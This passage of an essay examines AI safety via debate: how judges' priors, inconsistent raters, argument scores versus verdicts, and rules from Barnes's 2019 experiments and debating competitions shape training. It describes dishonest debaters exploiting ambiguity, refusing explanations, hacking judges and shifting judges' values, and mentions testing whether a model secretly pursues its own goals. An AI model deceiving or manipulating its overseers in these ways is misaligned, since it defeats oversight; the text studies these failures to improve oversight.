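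Still, the slave owner example doesn't show how to find a neutral scorer. A designer who removes the slave owner from the panel is relying on a moral view, though one that nearly everyone now shares. A designer who removed the meat eaters or the vegetarians from a panel on factory farming couldn't appeal to that kind of agreement.

### When the debate creates the view

A judge can report their values on a question only if they have some. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites sixty years of behavioural research showing that people often answer questions they have no opinion about. People also construct preferences on the spot from contextual cues, and interpret the same question differently. These problems are common in judgments about values.

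Ghafouri and colleagues examined two sets of ratings collected for RLHF. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority view on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Average ratings shifted by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. They conclude that the inconsistency is skewed in particular directions, so averaging wouldn't cancel it. Removing raters at random would also flip some close votes, and we can't tell from these figures which majority was closer to what people really value. But a "majority view" can depend heavily on whether researchers count people who contradict themselves.

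Moral judgments can also depend on the advocate, as the earlier experiments found. If a judge who has never thought about whether fish matter morally would side with whichever advocate was stronger, the verdict is weak evidence of the judge's values.

A moral view isn't faulty just because the judge formed it during a debate. People get many of their moral views from talking to others, and the judge's view about fish before the debate could be just as accidental as the one after it. But the verdict loses its authority when the debater has been trained to produce it. A travel agent who learns what customers like will sell them better holidays. If the agent can also change what customers like, their satisfaction no longer shows that the agent served their original tastes.

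### Whose verdict, and for whom?

Judges who have the same facts may still disagree. Suppose that after a debate about eating meat, 60 of 100 judges conclude that it is wrong and 40 conclude that it is not. If they are all estimating one objective fact, at least 40 of them are mistaken. But perhaps none of them are if each judge has authority over their own values. Relativists call a disagreement in which nobody is mistaken *faultless*.

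*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) draws a similar distinction for human feedback in general. Raters may make mistakes, which it calls label noise, or several answers may be valid for people who want different things, which it calls preference ambiguity. The training program receives the same votes in both cases.

A verdict reward treats the split as if it were noise. A debater that chooses its side earns 0.60 on average for "wrong" and 0.40 for "not wrong", so training pushes it to open with "wrong" every time. Users then always receive the answer "wrong", even though 40% of judges would decide "not wrong". Better-informed judges wouldn't solve this if they disagree about *w*, and *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* predicts that some disagreements about good and bad will survive any amount of reflection.

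Designers therefore have to decide what role judges play before deciding what to do about dissenters. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests that researchers can remove people who still don't give good data after training, provided this doesn't create too much bias. That is sensible if judges are measuring instruments. But *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* argues, in effect, that it makes little sense to treat people as legitimate stakeholders and then remove them for disagreeing with each other or with the designers.

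Another option is to let debaters argue that a question has no single answer. Irving and colleagues wanted judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully defends the admission. In the holiday debate, Alice might argue that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare, and Bob would then have to find an advantage of Bali that nothing about Alaska offsets. In a debate about meat, a debater might say that people who agree on all the facts will still disagree because they give different weight to animals. That may be the most accurate answer, but debaters can't be rewarded for it if only two answers are permitted. If designers permit it, they have to make sure that it doesn't win every time, because a debater that can always win by claiming ignorance is useless.

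*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* also suggests that an AI system facing such a disagreement could choose an action that is reasonable whoever is right, or hand the question back to people. This is often good advice, but it isn't neutral on factory farming, because the farms keep running while people deliberate, and one side thinks running them is wrong.

The largest gap in the argument from authority is that training judges also decide for other people. The traveller who prefers heat chooses only one holiday, but a judge whose verdict trains a model helps choose the answer it will give everyone who later asks. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that Anthropic's raters were largely crowd workers from white ethnic backgrounds. It argues that a model's outputs will inevitably reflect its raters' perspectives, which don't suit all users. Companies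 also train a second model to predict the ratings, which lets them apply a small group's preferences to many more outputs than people could score.

Commercial models already rank some moral principles very uniformly. Carro and colleagues sorted their dilemmas into 34 categories by the principles in conflict. When obeying the law conflicted with keeping a promise, the models consistently put the law first. Plenty of people would sometimes keep the promise. If many users adopt a model's ranking, later judges drawn from those users will agree with the debaters more often, and designers could easily mistake the growing agreement for better debating.

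The argument that people have authority over their own values supports letting users judge debates about their own questions, but it doesn't give a few hundred judges the right to settle those questions for everyone else. A representative panel would have a better claim to that right, though the claim would come from the fairness of the selection, and the panel's majority would still overrule its minority.

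### Factual questions that end in judgment

Many factual questions, like moral ones, can't be settled by a direct check such as looking at a pixel. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) calls a task *crisp* if people can verify success and experts reliably agree on the answer. A *fuzzy* task has no clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. People easily recognise a picture of a bus, for example, though hardly anyone can say exactly what makes it one. The difficult cases, which the paper calls *hard-to-supervise* fuzzy tasks, are those where human judgment is systematically flawed.

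Their main example is research into whether a new AI model secretly pursues goals of its own. That is a factual question, but nobody can safely answer it by giving the model a chance to do serious harm and watching, so researchers run substitute tests instead and judge what the results imply. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* gives a more ordinary example, an AI agent completing a research project in the quantitative social sciences. Even an expert would find it very hard to judge the result directly.

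Breaking such a question into parts doesn't remove the need for judgment. Experts may also disagree about a part, such as how relevant a particular experiment is. Bowkis and colleagues, who include Irving, point out that debate and similar methods assume that one person can judge each part clearly and correctly. The complexity result for debate depends on the same assumption. Breaking up a question still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they consider it an open question how often that is true.

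Putting the parts back together also takes judgment. Suppose each of ten papers doubles the odds that a model is safe. If the papers are independent, together they multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If they all rely on the same doubtful assumption, together they may only double the odds. Real cases fall in between, and people have to estimate where.

The first premise about meat has the same problem. What a caged hen feels is a matter of fact, but no instrument can measure it. A judge has to decide how much the hen's behaviour and brain reveal about it, so a debate about meat may end in a judgment call before it reaches the moral question.

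Researchers sometimes have to use expert opinion as the ground truth. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* includes a debate about how quickly quantum computers can solve a certain kind of logic problem. The question had no proven answer, so the organisers counted the expert opinion that both debaters held as correct, and one debater argued against it. All the judges identified the honest debater. This is a good result, but it shows only that judges can find out what experts believe, not whether those beliefs are true.

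Factual judgments do have the advantage that later evidence can overturn them. In the nineteenth century, most physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether. Michelson and Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905 led them to abandon it. Bowkis and colleagues note that this kind of correction works well in physics and less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. They don't think AI safety can rely on it, because the first serious mistake could be catastrophic.

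People change their moral views too, and most would say that those who stopped defending slavery corrected an error. But they base that judgment on their current moral views, and no experiment like the one in 1887 can confirm it. If judges moved from "not wrong" to "wrong" over ten years of AI debates about eating meat, people would see the change as progress or as mere persuasion depending on whether they already thought eating meat was wrong.

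## Should the judge credit the better argument instead of the side they end up believing?

If nobody can tell whether a moral verdict is correct, a designer could instead reward the better argument, even when the judge leans towards the other side. Judges in debating competitions already do roughly this. Some AI researchers have also doubted that a judge who votes for whatever they believe can teach debaters much, even on factual questions.

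### Demski's objection to the honest judge

In 2020, the alignment researcher Abram Demski argued that debaters get poor feedback, both early and late in training, from a judge who simply picks the answer that seems more likely to be true.

Early in training, both debaters argue badly, and a slightly better argument usually gets no reward because it doesn't change the judge's vote. Catching the opponent in a lie may not help either. If Bob shows that Alice invented a figure about caged hens, the judge learns that Alice is unreliable, but not that Bob's answer is right. Demski compared this to high-school debating, where the topics are so familiar that an honest vote would rarely depend on the speeches.

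In Demski's main example, the debaters have to add up a long list of numbers for a judge who can only add two at a time. Suppose the list is 3, 9, 4, 7, 8, 2, 6, 5. Alice says the total is 46 and Bob says it is 44. The debate is supposed to go like this:

1. Alice says that the first four numbers add up to 25 and the last four to 21.
2. Bob accepts the 21 but disputes the 25.
3. Alice splits the 25 into 12 for the first pair and 13 for the second.
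4. Bob disputes the 13. The judge adds 4 and 7 and gets 11.

Alice has made a mistake, but the judge hasn't seen that the total is 44, because nobody has shown that the last four numbers add up to 21. To accept Bob's answer, the judge has to assume that Bob would have disputed the 21 if it were wrong. That is a bad assumption early in training, when the debaters can't yet find mistakes reliably. An honest judge therefore has little reason to side with Bob, and the debaters have little reason to learn to split up the list.

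Late in training, the judge may trust the debaters too much. Suppose Alice always answers first and has learned to give the right answer. Bob has to give a different one, so the judge expects him to be wrong. In a mock debate by Demski about the sum of a list of numbers, the first debater says it is 92 and refuses to explain. The second says it is 91, because one half of the list adds up to 50 and the other to 41. The first debater replies that the judge trusts whoever goes first and that an explanation would only give the opponent something to attack, and wins. If judges vote this way, debaters have no reason to explain their answers, and the judge can no longer notice when the first answer is wrong.

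Demski also considered and rejected two simple alternatives. In the first, the judge treats every claim as true until someone refutes it, and every refutation as sound until someone refutes that, but this rewards whoever speaks last. In the second, the first debater caught saying something false loses, but then the safest strategy is to say very little.

The complaint about early training applies mostly to win-or-loss rewards. If the reward is the judge's final confidence in the debater's side, an argument that raises that confidence from 30% to 35% also raises the reward. When Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters in 2024, the judge also ruled on which answer was correct, and the training still made the judge more accurate, though their model could already put together an argument when training began.

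### How other researchers replied

Paul Christiano, a co-author of the 2018 proposal, suggested that a judge should interpret silence by how much time was left. When no time is left, the judge makes a best guess. If there was time for ten more exchanges and nobody disputed a claim, the judge should assume the debater could have defended it through all ten. In the adding example, Bob had time to dispute the 21 and didn't, so the judge can rely on it. A debater who explains an answer would also beat one who refuses, which solves the problem in the mock debate. Christiano acknowledged that the assumption is false early in training, and that it is an open research question how much a judge can infer from an undisputed claim.

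Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that designers could make the game symmetrical, so that the judge has no reason to trust one debater more. If both debaters give the same answer, the training program can draw new answers or move on to another question. Demski worried that two copies of one model might agree long before they are right. Shah expected simple techniques to solve this, such as rewarding varied answers with a bonus that shrinks during training.

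Agreement would probably be a bigger problem on moral questions. Commercial models already give the same answer to many dilemmas, so two copies would often have nothing to debate. Assigning the sides avoids this, and Demski agreed that it would greatly reduce the trouble with honest judging. However, the best answer may be "it depends", which a debater assigned to "yes" or "no" can't give.

Vanessa Kosoy, also an alignment researcher, defended the honest judge. She suggested making up for the weak early feedback with other data, for example by first training the models on debates between people.

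A proposal by Scott Garrabrant, which Demski relayed, goes furthest towards scoring arguments. The two debaters defend claims about unrelated questions and attack each other's defences, and the judge decides who did better overall. The judge can't vote for the answer they believe, because the debaters aren't answering the same question. Shah thought arguments about the same question would be easier to compare.

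### The rules OpenAI tried in 2019

Barnes and colleagues had already run into some of these problems with human debaters. They wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on a debate. Their questions came from a book of physics puzzles. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble floats in water, and the judge has to say whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when the ice melts.

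In free-form debates, dishonest debaters pretended not to understand questions and changed the subject. Some made a series of true claims within a misleading way of looking at the problem. Even smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate couldn't reliably find the right answer. The researchers ended up with stricter rules:

1. Both debaters simultaneously support their positions with two to four claims, in at most 250 characters.
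2. Each lists objections to the other's argument.
3. Each concedes or disputes the objections to their own argument.
4. One disputed objection becomes the subject of the next round, and the process repeats.
5. When the debaters have no disputes left or reach the limit on rounds, the judge rules on the last dispute. Whoever wins it wins the whole debate.

The judge therefore votes on one small claim instead of the original question. In the adding example, Bob would win because 4 and 7 make 11, even if the judge still didn't know the sum of the whole list.

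Debaters could still escape by using ambiguous words. In one example, a dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are only four, by counting three up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". The second count is right only if the range includes 5, but then 5 is counted twice. To prevent this, Barnes and colleagues let each debater cross-examine a copy of the other from an earlier point in the debate. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is now under attack, so it can't choose whichever meaning is convenient. With human debaters, the researchers had to imitate this by going back to the earlier round or using a teammate who hadn't seen the later rounds.

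Cross-examination could help with moral arguments too. Suppose a debater says that eating meat is natural and that natural things aren't wrong. If "natural" means "done by many animals", the first claim is true but the second is implausible, since many animals also kill their rivals' young. If "natural" means "proper for human beings", the first claim assumes what the debater is supposed to prove. A judge could penalise the switch between meanings without knowing whether eating meat is wrong.

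Other parts of the rules carry over less well to moral questions. Barnes and colleagues wanted questions with one clearly right answer, and ran into trouble when a supposedly dishonest debater turned out to have a reasonable case. Many moral questions don't meet that requirement. The rule that a debater caught lying should lose is also a problem. Barnes and colleagues thought that spotting a lie was much easier than weighing two whole cases. But a debater who gives nine good reasons why eating meat is wrong and one invented statistic would lose, even though the judge might still reasonably believe that eating meat is wrong.

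They also worried that the rule might teach little when both debaters are dishonest, because it doesn't reliably reward the one who lies less. This resembles Demski's complaint that an honest judge doesn't reward small improvements. One reader replied that the more blatant liar would usually get caught first, so lying less would earn some reward.

### How debating competitions do it

Debating competitions have long had to deal with judges who hold opinions about the topic. The World Universities Debating Championship (WUDC) assigns each team's position at random, so students often defend views they don't hold. WUDC's *Debating and Judging Manual* (2023) tells judges to imagine themselves as an "ordinary intelligent voter" who follows the news, has no settled view on the topic and isn't taken in by fallacies. The manual concedes that this voter is "quite unlike most, or perhaps any, real world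 people."

The text dates from the 2015 championship, and WUDC has since overhauled the manual, but the idea is common in competitive debating. WSDC's *Judge Training* (2023), written for the equivalent schools championships, describes the same imaginary voter. Schut (2007), in *Judges’ Guideline*, gives the example of a judge who opposes the death penalty. That judge can't rule against the side proposing it just because that side failed to persuade them.

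In a debate about factory-farmed meat, the WUDC rules would ask quite a lot of a judge:

- A vet who judges the debate mustn't use specialist knowledge of how chickens feel pain. If a debater gets this wrong and the opponent doesn't object, the claim stands unless it is wildly implausible or contradicts common knowledge.
- A judge who thinks only consequences matter mustn't assume this on a debater's behalf. If one side argues that killing animals for food is wrong whatever the benefits, the other side has to explain why benefits should count.
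- If one side ignores an important argument, the judge treats it as still true within the debate, even if the judge could refute it easily.
- A side that contradicts itself can't get full credit for both claims.

The second rule deals with the disagreement over how much an animal's suffering matters compared with a person's. The competition judge has to use whichever weight the debaters defended better, while a judge who votes for what they believe uses their own.

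The judge's prior can still affect the result. WUDC rules count an appeal to "widely shared moral intuitions" as a reason, and give little or no credit to claims that no ordinary intelligent voter would believe. In a society where nearly everyone eats meat, these rules make it easier to argue that eating it is fine. Two centuries ago, some defences of slavery might have earned credit under the same rules.

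Telling people to rate the argument doesn't guarantee that they will. Belief bias appears even when people are asked to judge only the reasoning, so a competition judge who dislikes a conclusion may sincerely think the argument for it was weak.

### Why the winner may not be the side to believe

WUDC bars judges from using their personal opinions because those opinions could make one side much harder to win from, which would be unfair in a contest of skill between teams who didn't choose their sides. But on a factual question, AI debate needs the false side to be harder to win from. This truth advantage comes partly from the judge's background knowledge. For example, a judge who knows that the earth is round should be hard to persuade that it is flat.

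Suppose a judge starts at odds of 9 to 1 against a claim, and the debater for the claim presents evidence twice as strong as the opponent's. The judge ends at 9 to 2 against, which is an 18% chance that the claim is true. A judge who scores only the debate would still give the win to the debater for the claim. If the judge's prior is accurate, that debater is wrong 82% of the time in such cases. This doesn't matter much in a competition, because people generally don't believe a claim just because the team defending it won.

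Undisputed arguments cause a similar problem. Elizabeth Barnes played both sides in one of the 2019 physics debates. She was fairly sure that the dishonest side's argument about water squirting from two pipes was wrong, but she couldn't find the flaw. Under competition rules, that argument would count in the dishonest side's favour. Christiano's rule has the same weakness, because it also treats an undisputed claim as defensible.

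### When the ratings and the verdicts disagree

Carro and colleagues collected both kinds of judgment on moral dilemmas and other subjective questions. Their debate judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had to consider which debater was more convincing, but its final verdict had to name the right stance. It sided more often with models defending their own prior view.

OpenAI's GPT-5-chat compared pairs of arguments by the same model about the same question, one for that model's own view and one against it, without knowing which was which. In separate comparisons, it chose the more relevant argument, the clearer one and the one with better evidence. On all three qualities, it preferred the arguments *against* the model's own view, and this preference is very unlikely to be due to chance. It also found those arguments slightly more aggressive.

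Carro and colleagues suggest that defending something one doesn't believe takes more effort and produces more elaborate arguments, as studies of human liars have found. They doubt that this applies straightforwardly to AI. Alternatively, a model defending an unpopular answer may have more to explain. Few people need to be told why a personal trainer shouldn't claim false certifications, but a debater who says the trainer should has to give a reason.

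The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of asking about quality instead of the right answer, because the two AI systems came from different companies and one read whole debates while the other read single arguments. A better test would have the same judge read the same debates and report both a verdict and a score. Still, GPT-5-chat probably shared many of the debaters' views, so its preference for arguments against those views doesn't look like belief bias.

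Suppose the same pattern held in training for the question about the personal trainer. A debater that chose its own side and earned a quality score would learn to recommend claiming false certifications, because that answer produces the higher-rated argument. Rewarding the verdict would probably have favoured honesty. Most people would prefer to reward the verdict here, but only because they already think the trainer should be honest. Carro and colleagues had no correct answers to compare against, so their results can't show whether the ratings or the verdicts were closer to moral truth.

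Costello and colleagues' first experiment gives some reason to distrust quality ratings on factual questions, because participants gave higher ratings to the arguments for conspiracy theories. They heard only one side, so an opponent might have changed their ratings. Quality ratings can also vary between raters, as they did for the two law graduates in Suttle and Lillis's study.

### What would change if the score replaced the verdict

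An argument score would fix Demski's problem with early training, because a debater could earn more for a better argument even if the judge's opinion didn't change. It would also weaken the incentive to side with the judge, since a debater gains nothing by learning the judge's views if the judge can set them aside. Researchers would need to test how well judges can do this on moral questions, for example by having people with opposite views on eating meat score the same debates.

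Rewarding the better argument would not stop judge hacking. An argument score doesn't directly measure correctness either, and a judge who is impressed by length or confident language will probably reward them in both scores and verdicts. Critics that learned to win with long, emphatic objections might do even better under an argument score, because every objection the opponent has no time to answer would count in their favour. Cross-examination and word limits would help, but designers can also use those with a verdict reward.

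Scoring arguments would also make it harder to detect a judge who follows the better advocate. When the verdict determines the reward, a stronger debater winning from both sides of a question is a warning sign, but a judge who scores arguments is supposed to produce that result.

The most serious new fault of scoring arguments is that debaters that choose their own sides would drift towards whichever answer is easiest to argue for impressively. Users who later receive only the opening answer might then get one that no judge believed. A verdict reward makes these debaters drift towards answers that judges accept, which people can at least defend as what someone believed after hearing both sides.

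Assigning the sides avoids this, because the score then can't affect which answer a debater defends. Designers could use assigned sides and an argument score to teach models to argue, then have judges vote on the answers in separate debates. The votes would still depend on the judges' priors, but the debaters would have learned to make a good case for answers the judges initially reject.
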